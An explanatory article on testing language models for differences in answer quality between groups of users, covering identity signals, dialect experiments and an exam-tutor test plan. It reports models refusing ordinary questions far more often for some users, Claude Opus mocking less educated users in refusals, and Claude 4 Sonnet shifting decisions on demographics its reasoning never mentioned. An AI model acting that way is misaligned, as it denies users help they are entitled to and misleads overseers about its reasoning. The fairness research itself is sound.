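# Testing language models before release for differences in answer quality between groups of users

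## What a quality gap between users is

A quality gap is a systematic difference in how good a large language model's answers are for different groups of users who have the same need. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, base their answers on all the text they receive, which often includes more than the question. It can include the user's name, notes from earlier conversations, or a self-description the user entered on a settings page. A company can test for quality gaps before releasing a model by sending it the same request with different details about the user and comparing the answers.

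Suppose two students are preparing for the same algebra exam with the same AI tutor. Their accounts differ only in the name stored in the tutor's memory, which is Greg for one and Jamal for the other. Both paste in the same practice question: for which values of k does x² + kx + 9 = 0 have exactly one real solution? Greg gets a full derivation: a quadratic ax² + bx + c = 0 has exactly one real solution when its discriminant, b² − 4ac, equals zero, so k² − 36 = 0 and k is 6 or −6. Jamal gets three friendly lines that suggest looking for a perfect square and then state the same two values. Both answers are correct. But if the exam changes the equation to 2x² + kx + 3 = 0, Greg can work out that k² = 24, while Jamal, who never saw the discriminant, probably cannot.

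The case is invented, but products already have the features it requires. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT feature for homework and test preparation that sets the level of a lesson by asking about the student's skill and using memory of previous chats.

The name in the tutor's memory is an identity signal, meaning anything in the model's input that indicates who the user is. Other signals include outright statements ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentions of things that people associate with a group, and dialect, all of which *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) studied. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a product takes speech, the user's voice also carries cues to age and gender.

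Matched prompts, often called counterfactual prompts in the literature, are identical except for the identity signal. Greg and Jamal ask the same thing and have shown the same skill, so a consistent difference between their answers has to come from the change of name. However, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) caution in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that swapping names misses differences that arise because groups write differently or ask about different things.

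### Fairness toward the user

The tutor is working for Jamal, not judging him, so the relevant standard is first-person fairness, which means fairness toward the person using the chatbot. The OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues popularised the term. Most earlier research on fair algorithms dealt with what they call third-person fairness, which is fairness toward people whom an institution uses a model to assess, such as loan applicants, defendants awaiting sentence, and candidates whose résumés a program screens.

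Tests for third-person fairness compare decisions about people described in the prompt. DiscrimEval, for example, describes people who are equal except for age, gender and race and asks whether each should get a job or a loan. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) explains that it measures how far the probability of a "yes" differs between groups. Statistical parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, can't be applied to tutoring, because students receive explanations rather than decisions. The relevant identity in tutoring is also that of the person typing, not of somebody the prompt describes. A model could therefore approve loans for Greg and Jamal at the same rate and still teach one of them less when they use it as a tutor.

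*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2022 taxonomy, separates "allocative harms", where a system withholds opportunities or resources such as jobs and housing, from "quality-of-service harms", where a system performs worse for some groups of people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep this distinction in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. The taxonomy counts extra labour as part of a quality-of-service harm, which fits tutoring well. Jamal could probably get the general method by asking for it, but he would have to know that there was one.

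The two kinds of fairness sometimes overlap. A student who asks a tutor to mark a practice essay is both the user and the person being assessed. If a teacher uploads the same essay, the teacher is the user and the student is only being assessed.

### How an answer can be worse

An answer to the exam question could serve a student poorly in at least six ways, and a tester needs more knowledge to notice some than others.

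| The answer is | In the algebra example | What a tester needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | It gives k = 6 and misses k = −6 | An answer key |
| Incomplete | It gives both values without the step that produces them | A list of the steps in a full solution |
| Pitched too low | It replaces the discriminant with a trick that suits easy numbers | Knowledge of what the exam requires |
| Refused | The tutor declines because the question comes from an exam paper | A count of refusals |
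| Condescending | It adds that many people find this hard and that the theory is nothing to worry about | A reader, since every fact may be right |
| Praising where it should correct | The student submits k = 6 as a finished solution and gets congratulations | Student work with a known mistake in it |

Wrong answers and refusals are the easiest to count, but the tutor in the opening example would pass a test that counted only these, because it gave Jamal the right values. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) separates access, meaning whether the user gets help at all, from the quality of the interaction that follows. Refusal rates measure only access. Eloundou and colleagues score refusals and nine other criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

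A general list of quality criteria can miss behaviours that matter in teaching. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a fairness test for AI tutors, covers scaffolding (breaking a problem into steps that the student can manage), corrective feedback, and answer leakage, where the tutor gives away a solution that the student was supposed to find. Because of leakage, a fuller answer can be worse. A worked derivation helps a student who is checking a practice paper but spoils the exercise for one who asked for a hint. Testers therefore have to decide what a good answer to each request would be before they compare answers.

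Reading thousands of answers for completeness and tone takes many teachers, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares the tested model's answers.

### When a difference is legitimate

Legitimate adaptation is a change in the answer that responds to a need the user has shown or stated, rather than to a guess based on group membership. A simpler answer would have been good tutoring if Jamal had written that he was new to quadratics or had got two warm-up questions wrong. The skill questions in OpenAI's study mode are a direct way to identify such a need. A tutor's memory is more ambiguous because it may contain a student's name, which doesn't justify slowing down, or a record that the student mixed up signs last week, which does.

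Wang and colleagues point out that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly, and that fairness tests often fail to separate the two. By their count, 32 of 37 earlier benchmarks treated any difference between groups as a fault. Yet some questions have different correct answers for different people. The military draft in the United States applies only to men, and some health questions depend on the user's sex. A developer who trained a model to pass a test that penalised every difference could make its answers to such questions worse.

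It is harder to say where adaptation should stop. Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of a high-school student who wants suggestions for universities. If she says in her request that she is Black, she has arguably asked for that to count. If she only mentions volunteering with an organisation that serves Black communities, she has not, and a list of historically Black colleges would rest on a guess. Ambilduke and colleagues accept demographic tailoring only when the user explicitly requests it. They observe that existing benchmarks are inconsistent on this, so the same behaviour may score well on one as personalization and badly on another as stereotyping. The definition used here is somewhat looser, because it counts mistakes in a student's work as a shown need even if the student never asks for an easier explanation.

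Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that one can defend demographic personalization by its expected benefit to the user. If students from a certain background more often prefer a simpler explanation, for example, simplifying for all of them might serve the average student better. The main reply, which they also give, is that nobody can reliably infer such attributes from a name. The reply seems even stronger in tutoring. Suppose the tutor is right about the group, and six in ten of its members do want the simpler version. The other four get a weaker lesson without knowing it, when the tutor could have learned each student's preference by asking one question.

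Some details about a user indicate both who they are and what they need. A note that English is a student's second language is a reason to use plainer sentences, but not to leave out the discriminant. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a similar split, in which style may follow the user while the core content stays the same. This works well for algebra but handles condescension less well, because condescension is a matter of style and still makes an answer worse.

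A difference can also be objectionable without being a quality gap. If Greg's tutor illustrates parabolas with baseball and Jamal's with basketball, and both explain the discriminant equally well, neither student gets a worse lesson. The choice of sports may well reflect a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues measure stereotypes separately from response quality, and first-person fairness covers both problems.

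### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Settings meant to remove this randomness do not always remove all of it, according to earlier work cited in *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports. If both students had asked again, Jamal might have got the derivation and Greg the three friendly lines.

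A single pair of answers can suggest a bias that doesn't exist. Let p be the share of answers to Greg that contain the full derivation, and q the share for Jamal. If a tester draws one answer for each, the chance that only Greg gets the derivation is p(1 − q), and the chance that only Jamal gets it is q(1 − p). If the name has no effect and the tutor writes the full derivation half the time for everybody, then p = q = 0.5. On average, one pair in four will then look like the opening example, and another one in four will look like a bias against Greg.

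Eloundou and colleagues deal with the same problem, in their case for stereotypes, by subtracting the reverse cases from the forward ones. Applied to the tutor, the subtraction gives

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q,

which is simply the difference between the two rates. With p = 0.70 and q = 0.55, for instance, 31.5% of pairs favour Greg and 16.5% favour Jamal, and the difference is 15 percentage points. A gap is thus a property of many answers. Neither student could detect this one, since each sees only one side of it, and an individual example of unequal treatment (a pair of screenshots, say) is at most a reason to run a test.

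Collecting many answers doesn't remove two other sources of error. A single name is a poor stand-in for a group, because a model may have learned associations with that particular name. The pain-treatment audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group for this reason. Any edit to a prompt can also shift the answers somewhat, even if it has nothing to do with identity. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that testers should measure how much harmless rewording changes the answers before they interpret the effect of changing the person. Without this comparison, testers may mistake a model's general sensitivity to wording for bias.

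### Who can test, and when

The developer is the company that trains and releases the general model. The deployer is the company, school or agency that builds a product, such as a tutor, on that model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", in a way close to the European Union's AI Act. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with study mode.

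A developer can test a model before release, while it can still retrain the model or hold it back. It has the fullest access to the model and to the people who can fix it, and a fault it misses may reappear in every product built on that model. But it has to predict what users will do, a difficulty that Raman and colleagues stress. They argue that fairness emerges in use, so providers that do not deploy products themselves have mainly indirect duties, such as research and disclosure. That seems reasonable for uses a developer could not foresee, but less persuasive for homework and exam preparation, which OpenAI itself advertises.

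A deployer can test before launch, and it knows things that the developer may not, such as the syllabus, the students' ages, and which details about them the product puts in the prompt. It also controls the instructions that turn a general model into a tutor. OpenAI's study mode, for example, launched with custom system instructions, text that the company adds to steer the model's responses. A test of the same model without those instructions would not have evaluated the tutor that students used.

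Outside researchers mostly get involved after students are already using the product. They are free of the company's commercial incentives, but they often lack access to its data and to the inner workings of its models. Companies can reduce this disadvantage by sharing research materials. For example, OpenAI shared the system messages from its study *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) so that others could run similar experiments. To learn about the tests a developer ran before release, outsiders depend largely on the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

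## Choosing the uses, the groups and the identity signals

Testers can't cover every request from every kind of user, so they have to choose which uses of the product to test, which groups to compare, and how to signal a user's group in the prompts. Each choice limits which differences they can find. For example, testers who use only algebra explanations and American names can't discover that an AI tutor gives vaguer essay feedback to students who write Indian English.

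### Which uses to test

The choice of uses naturally starts with what people do with the product. A deployer with a running tutor can count the requests in its logs, and a developer can use logs from its previous model. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, justified their choice of programming questions partly by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

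Besides solving problems, students use language models to clarify difficult concepts, paraphrase hard texts, brainstorm essay ideas and write whole assignments, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025). Frequency shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing which uses to test. A student may ask for help with algebra every day and for advice on which courses to take only once, but bad advice on courses could do more harm and take longer to notice.

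Many bias benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) skip this step and use artificial questions, which are inexpensive to run and easy to score. BBQ, one of the best known, includes questions about whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths, which few users would ask a chatbot. Researchers who use these benchmarks hope that a model with little bias on artificial questions will also show little in real tasks.

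Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this hope for stereotypes about gender and occupation. Their artificial test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). Their three realistic tasks asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a sketch of a fictional user for product designers, and a short paragraph about a worker for someone learning English. All four tests covered the same 40 occupations, half of them mostly female and half mostly male. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation for each realistic task, and the researchers recorded whether each text's pronouns were mostly male or mostly female.

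Three measures summarise the results. Let m be the male share for an occupation and f the female share. Neutrality is the average of |m − f| over the occupations, and skew is the average of m − f. Stereotype is the average of the share for the occupation's real majority gender minus the share for the other gender. If male-majority and female-majority occupations were equally common in the test, a model that always matched the real majority, making every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, would score 0 on skew but 1, the worst possible value, on the other two.

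If the artificial test were a good guide to the realistic tasks, it would rank the models in roughly the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The nine correlations between the artificial test and the realistic tasks averaged 0.12. For the language-learning exercises, they were 0.18 on neutrality, −0.39 on skew and 0.54 on stereotype. The realistic tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another, with averages of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18.

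This evidence is limited, even though the study generated thousands of texts. Lum and colleagues tested nine models but could run the artificial test on only seven, because it requires word probabilities, which they could not get for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models are old, and the researchers did not validate their tasks for realism. The language-learning task measures who appears in a text, so it doesn't test for gaps in teaching quality. Even so, the results give developers no grounds for treating a good benchmark score as evidence about tutoring. The weak correlations between realistic tasks are also a reason to test explanations, hints and feedback separately.

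### Which groups to compare

The relevant groups depend on the country. In India, a tester would probably start with caste and the language of schooling, because students who went to school in Hindi or Tamil often compete for university places with students who learned everything in English. In the United States, race and type of school are more obvious choices. Researchers have built student profiles using such traits for both countries. A list made for one country works poorly in another, since an American test would probably omit caste, and in England "public school" can mean an expensive private school.

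A group is worth including when there is some reason to expect a gap, such as a history of unequal treatment in education, and when the product gives the model information that can indicate who belongs to the group. Even if a tutoring model receives no names or profiles, it still receives students' writing, which may indicate their group.

Combinations of attributes multiply quickly. Suppose an Indian test uses the following attributes:

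- caste category: General, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, the official categories behind reserved university places (4 values)
- gender: girl or boy (2)
- language of schooling: English or a regional language (2)
- home: city or village (2)
- family income: low, middle or high (3)

Covering every combination takes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 profiles. With 100 questions, that makes 9,600 prompts, not counting repeats.

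The alternative that needs the fewest prompts is to start from one fixed profile and change one attribute at a time. That takes 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9 profiles and 900 prompts. But it can miss a gap that appears only when attributes are combined. For example, a tutor might give equally good explanations to girls from cities and boys from villages, but worse ones to girls from villages.

As a compromise, testers can draw profiles at random from the 96. If they collect 4,800 answers this way, about 2,400 will go to girls and 2,400 to boys, and the same answers can be regrouped to compare castes or incomes. But each profile will get only about 50 answers, too few to say much about it. Testers who worry about a particular combination should name it in advance and collect extra answers for it.

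### Which identity signal to use

The same group can reach the model through very different text. The table compares five kinds of signal.

| Signal | Where it occurs in real use | What else it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated profile | Rarely in a homework question, more often on a settings page | It can read as a request to adapt the answer | Gaps that arise only when the model guesses the group |
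| Name | In products that pass account names to the model | Suggested class, age, religion or region | Groups that names don't indicate, and differences in how people write |
| Stored memory or custom instructions | In products with these features | Interests and past difficulties that come with the identity | Gaps for new users, whose memory is empty |
| Dialect or non-native writing | In every message from users who write that way | The wording of the question itself | Gaps for group members who type in standard English |
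| Cues over a conversation | In many long conversations | The topic, and the prestige of the places mentioned | Gaps in the first answer |

A stated profile is the least ambiguous signal, and for some attributes, such as the type of school, it is almost the only one. Testers often write it as a short biography, and it works best in the student's own voice. Delikoura and colleagues cite earlier work in which first-person prompts drew more emotional or biased answers than third-person ones, so "I go to a public school" may have a different effect from "the student goes to a public school". However, volunteering an attribute can count as a request to tailor the answer to it, so some of the difference may be legitimate adaptation.

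Names avoid this problem, because nobody includes a name to get a simpler explanation. They are also easy to swap in recorded conversations. But a name suggests more than one trait. Few American parents have called a son Greg in recent decades, so Greg and Jamal may differ in suggested age as well as race. Indian surnames often indicate caste, but many families use one that doesn't. Testers can use several names per group and match them on typical birth year and, where records allow, on the parents' education.

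To test identity signals in stored memory, a tester can fill the tutor's notes with the same neutral facts for every user, such as the exam date and the chapter the class has reached, and change only the line about identity. This imitates the product closely if the tester knows the format the product uses to insert its notes. If a line about past mistakes is added along with the identity line, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of identity.

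### What dialect experiments have found

Researchers have studied dialect with ordinary questions that have an answer key, which makes the results easy to interpret. To build ReDial, the main dataset, Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite questions from seven existing benchmarks. This produced 1,216 pairs of questions with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in the dialect. The writers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that the rewrites kept every number and condition. In late 2024, GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the standard questions and 71.6% of the rewritten ones.

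Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test on newer models with a revised version of the dataset. These are the results for GPT-5.5 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step:

| Task | Correct in standard English | Correct in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Logic | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Programming | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| All | 91.1% | 88.0% |

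With a gap of three points, the share of wrong answers rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy in maths fell from 76.3% to 69.3%. All eight models that Yang tested did worse overall on the dialect questions, by between 1.5 and 5.7 points. The dataset had changed, so subtracting these gaps from the 2024 ones doesn't measure progress.

Dialect can affect explanations too. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert 2,850 exam-style questions into African American English. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and maths subjects and from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. Its explanations also became easier to read, rising from 40.5 to 48.5 on the Flesch scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on sentence and word length. All seven models in the study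 shifted in the same direction. The fall in accuracy is clearer evidence of a quality gap than the change in readability, because an easier explanation is not necessarily a worse one and the Flesch score doesn't measure whether a step is missing.

The cause of such a gap is harder to establish, because converting a question into dialect may change its meaning as well as the identity it signals. When Zhou and colleagues converted their questions back into standard English, 93.7% kept the same meaning, so faulty conversions could explain part of the lost accuracy. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a stricter check for a different task, labelling the sentiment of social media posts. The researchers made two dialect versions of each post and kept only the posts that received the same label in both. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between dialect and standard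 English remained, so conversion errors explained little of it.

Dialect may also lower answer quality simply because the text is unusual. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding typos to the standard questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the dialect versions. The larger models still did worse on the dialect. Testers can use typos as a control in the same way, to check whether dialect lowers answer quality more than messy text does.

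Having people rewrite questions in a dialect is expensive, so many tests apply grammatical rules by computer instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for six varieties of English. With Indian English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.5% on school science questions and from 71.5% to 68.8% on MMLU, a harder set of exam questions. Real gaps may be larger, because Lin and colleagues found that rule-made dialect lowered accuracy less than human rewriting did. The rules miss speakers' turns of phrase and can also overuse dialect grammar. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, applied dialect features at the highest attested density, which it describes as a deliberate worst case.

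Pan and colleagues also report much larger losses, up to about 20 points, on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Those figures should be read cautiously, because if a tester keeps only the questions a model got right, the model's score cannot rise, and even harmless rewording would turn some right answers wrong. A fairer comparison uses all the questions in both versions.

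Even a careful dialect test can't fully establish whether a model misunderstands the question or treats the writer differently. The student gets a worse answer either way, but the fix depends on the cause. If dialect produces a gap and names don't, misunderstanding is the more likely cause.

Asking the model to identify the user's dialect is an unreliable way to check whether it detected the signal. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to tell varieties of English apart. Yet Yang could predict from the internal states of nine small models, with at least 99% accuracy, whether a question was in African American or standard English. The two studies used different models and dialects, but together they suggest that a model might react to a dialect it can't identify.

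### Why the rest of the prompt matters

Even a well-chosen signal can give a falsely reassuring result if the prompt is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. The prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. With these simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points.

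The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points for the open model Mistral Small 24B, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the decision removed the difference in the last three models. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in that condition, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it. Wherever differences appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

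Karvonen and Marks also tested an indirect cue. They anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models again favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region. Their best evidence that race played a part is that the difference shrank when they neutralised the models' internal pattern associated with race, which they had located using other data. A tutor can pick up similar cues when a student mentions a school, a church or a neighbourhood over several messages.

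The direction of these results probably doesn't carry over to tutoring, because hiring decisions concern third-person fairness, which is fairness to the people being judged rather than to the user. So a tester should look for gaps in both directions.

Context seems to matter more generally, so a test should include everything in the real prompt. A tutor's prompt, for example, contains system instructions, a syllabus and perhaps a limit on the length of answers. A strict length limit should be tested separately, because it forces the model to leave something out, and what it leaves out might depend on the student. Testers should compare the answers even when they can read the model's reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

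### A test plan for an exam-preparation tutor

Suppose a company wants to release an AI tutor for American students aged 16 to 18 preparing for university entrance exams. Its trial logs show four uses worth testing: explaining a solution, giving a hint, commenting on a worked answer, and drawing up a study plan. Teachers write 30 requests for each use, 120 in all, and note what a good answer should contain. Every worked answer includes a known mistake. All prompts contain the tutor's real system instructions and the same neutral notes about the exam and syllabus.

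| Signal | Versions of each request | Requests | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the tutor's memory | 20: five names each for Black girls, Black boys, white girls and white boys | 120 | 2,400 |
| The same names with a strict length limit | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Profile in the custom instructions | 4: public or private school, combined with English or another language at home | 120 | 480 |
| Writing | 4: standard English, African American English, the English of second-language learners, and standard English with typos | 120 | 480 |
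| Cues over a conversation | 4: two mention a mostly Black youth organisation and two a mostly white one | 30 | 120 |
| No signal, harmless rewording | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| Total | | | 4,440 |

If the company collects five answers to each prompt, it will have 22,200 answers to score. In the main comparison of names, each of the four groups receives 3,000 of them. Speakers of African American English and second-language learners rewrite the requests for the writing test, but leave the equations and mistakes unchanged. In answers to students who speak another language at home, the scorers check whether every step and correction is included, not whether the prose is equally complex.

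Among other gaps, the plan has no names that suggest Latino or Asian students. Adding both would double the first row from 2,400 prompts to 4,800. A company that can't run the whole plan could use three names per group instead of five, which would cut the first row from 2,400 prompts to 1,440. Dropping one of the four uses would be a worse way to shrink the plan, because the results of Lum and colleagues give little reason to expect that a model that gives good hints to every group will also give good feedback to every group.

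## Testing explanations and exam answers

Quality gaps are easiest to test for with questions that have an answer key. A tester asks the model the same questions with different descriptions of the user, then counts the right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each description. Explanations are harder to test, because two correct explanations can be pitched at such different levels that only one helps the student.

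### Questions with an answer key

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. One describes a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another describes Jimmy, who comes from a small town in Texas, had little schooling, and likes fishing and fixing old cars. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B with each biography and without one, and marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused.

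On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to users with little education and to non-native speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama 3 and not significant for GPT-4. Non-native speakers with little education generally got the worst results.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, including their hobbies and the way they write. Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that the results are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. They therefore ran a tighter comparison, using pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording that differed only in education. These are the shares of science questions that each model answered correctly:

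| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, high education | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, low education | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, high education | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, low education | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the well-educated one, and for the Iranian users the gap was 25.5 points. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 was less accurate with every biography than without one, and less accurate for the well-educated American than for the less educated one. A tester who compared only the well-educated American with the prompt without a biography would report a 21-point bias against educated Americans. Most of that loss probably came from adding any biography at all, so the right baseline is another biography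 of similar length.

One biography is also too few to represent a group. When given two biographies of Iranians with little schooling from another set, Claude scored about 80% on the same questions, ten points above its score in the table. GPT-4 lost two to three points with that set's biographies of less educated users, but almost nothing here.

Refusals explain part of Claude's result. Over both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education and 3.6% of those asked without a biography. It declined to tell a Russian villager which kind of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, and offered to talk about fishing or folk music instead. Without a biography, it correctly answered nuclear bombs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated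 users. The share was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. In one crude example, Claude began its reply to a question about investing with a stage direction saying that it was speaking in broken English.

Testers should report refusals separately from accuracy, because refusals and wrong answers need different fixes. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions from one group and gets 950 right. It refuses 100 of another group's 1,000 questions and gets 855 of the remaining 900 right. Overall accuracy is 95% for the first group and 85.5% for the second, but accuracy on the questions it answered is 95% for both, so the developer needs to change when the model refuses. If the model had instead answered all of the second group's questions and got 145 wrong, overall accuracy would still be 85.5%, but changing when it refuses would not help.

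Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures do not describe current products. Yang's 2026 results, described above, show that newer models can still lose accuracy when the user's dialect changes. But dialect changes the wording of the question itself, which a biography does not. Repeating the biography test on a new model takes only 9,085 prompts, because each of the 1,817 questions is asked once with each of four biographies and once without one.

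The choice of questions matters more than it did in 2024. If a model gets 99% of an easy set right for one group and 98% for another, its error rate is twice as high for the second group, but a tester may dismiss the one-point difference. Harder questions leave more room for a gap to appear. Even with harder questions, a multiple-choice test can't show that a correct answer leaves out the method, as Jamal's did.

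### Choosing a level and writing an explanation

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) designed two tasks in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* to measure how a model sets the level of its teaching. They described the student to the model with a single trait, such as "low-income", "female" or "physically disabled", using 27 traits in six categories: race and ethnicity, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They ran every experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and some on six other models.

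In the ranking task, the model receives several shuffled texts on one subject and picks the most suitable one for the student. The texts include news stories written at three levels for people learning English, and maths problems with solutions at five levels. The score for a trait is the average level the model picks for students with that trait.

In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation of one of 207 subjects. The researchers scored each explanation with three readability formulas, which estimate the American school grade needed to follow a text, and averaged the three scores. A score of 8 means eighth grade, about age 13, and a score of 13 means the first year of college.

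To compare traits within a category, they convert the averages into standard scores. Let F be the average for one trait, M the mean of all the averages in its category, and σ the standard deviation of those averages. Then

Z = (F − M) / σ.

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average of |Z| over the category, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the largest Z minus the smallest.

Suppose a tutor's explanations average grade level 9 for low-income students, 10 for middle-income students and 11 for high-income students. The mean is 10 and σ is about 0.82, so the Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. MAB, the average of their absolute values, is 0.82. MDB, the difference between the highest and lowest, is 2.45.

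A serious weakness of these measures is that, as printed, they show how the groups are spread out relative to one another but not how large the gaps are. If the three averages were 9.9, 10 and 10.1, σ would shrink along with the differences, and MAB and MDB would again be 0.82 and 2.45. With only two groups, the formulas always give 1 and 2, however small the gap. Weissburg and colleagues report the highest MAB for income and the lowest bias, on both measures, for sex and for race and ethnicity. If they calculated the scores as printed, this ranking does not show that income made the largest difference in grade levels. Testers who use these measures should publish the plain averages next to them.

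The direction of the differences also depended on the task. When choosing among the news texts, GPT-4o picked harder ones for disabled students than for able-bodied students, but it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. Gemini and Llama went against common stereotypes in every category when choosing texts, but followed them for disability, income and national origin when writing explanations. If one developer ran only the first task and another only the second, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

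There is some reason to trust the writing task more than the ranking task. The researchers included descriptions that ought to change the level, such as "beginner" and "expert". In the writing task, the scores rose as expected, from about grade 7 for a child to 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert. In the ranking task, many models gave "expert" and "high-income" students easier texts than expected. Other testers could use the same check, because a measure that fails to separate beginners from experts is unlikely to be informative about income.

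Llama 3.1 also refused to choose a text more than 90% of the time when the student was "black" or "native american", but less than 20% of the time for every other trait. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating the bias scores. This was reasonable for a measure of difficulty, but the scores therefore leave out what may be the largest difference in treatment in the experiment.

Some differences between the explanations had little to do with difficulty. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about trading apples for oranges, and to a high-income student with one about international business. All the models often replied in Spanish to a "hispanic" student, even though the prompt was in English.

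The prompts encouraged such guesses by instructing the model to personalise the lesson based on "your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic", while giving it only one demographic trait. The results therefore show what a model assumes when it has to guess, but not how often a tutor would guess unprompted. A developer can measure this by running the tutor's real instructions with and without an instruction to personalise.

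### Profiles that combine several traits

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, extended this design to whole profiles and to two countries. Every profile includes income, college, location, gender and disability. Indian profiles also include caste, language of schooling and school board, while American profiles add race and type of school. The researchers sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

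Each model chose among maths problems with solutions at five levels of difficulty. It also explained 21 competition maths problems from MATH-50 and 50 maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, for a total of 7,100 written explanations per model and country. The prompts again included an instruction to suit the explanation to the student's "background and learning level".

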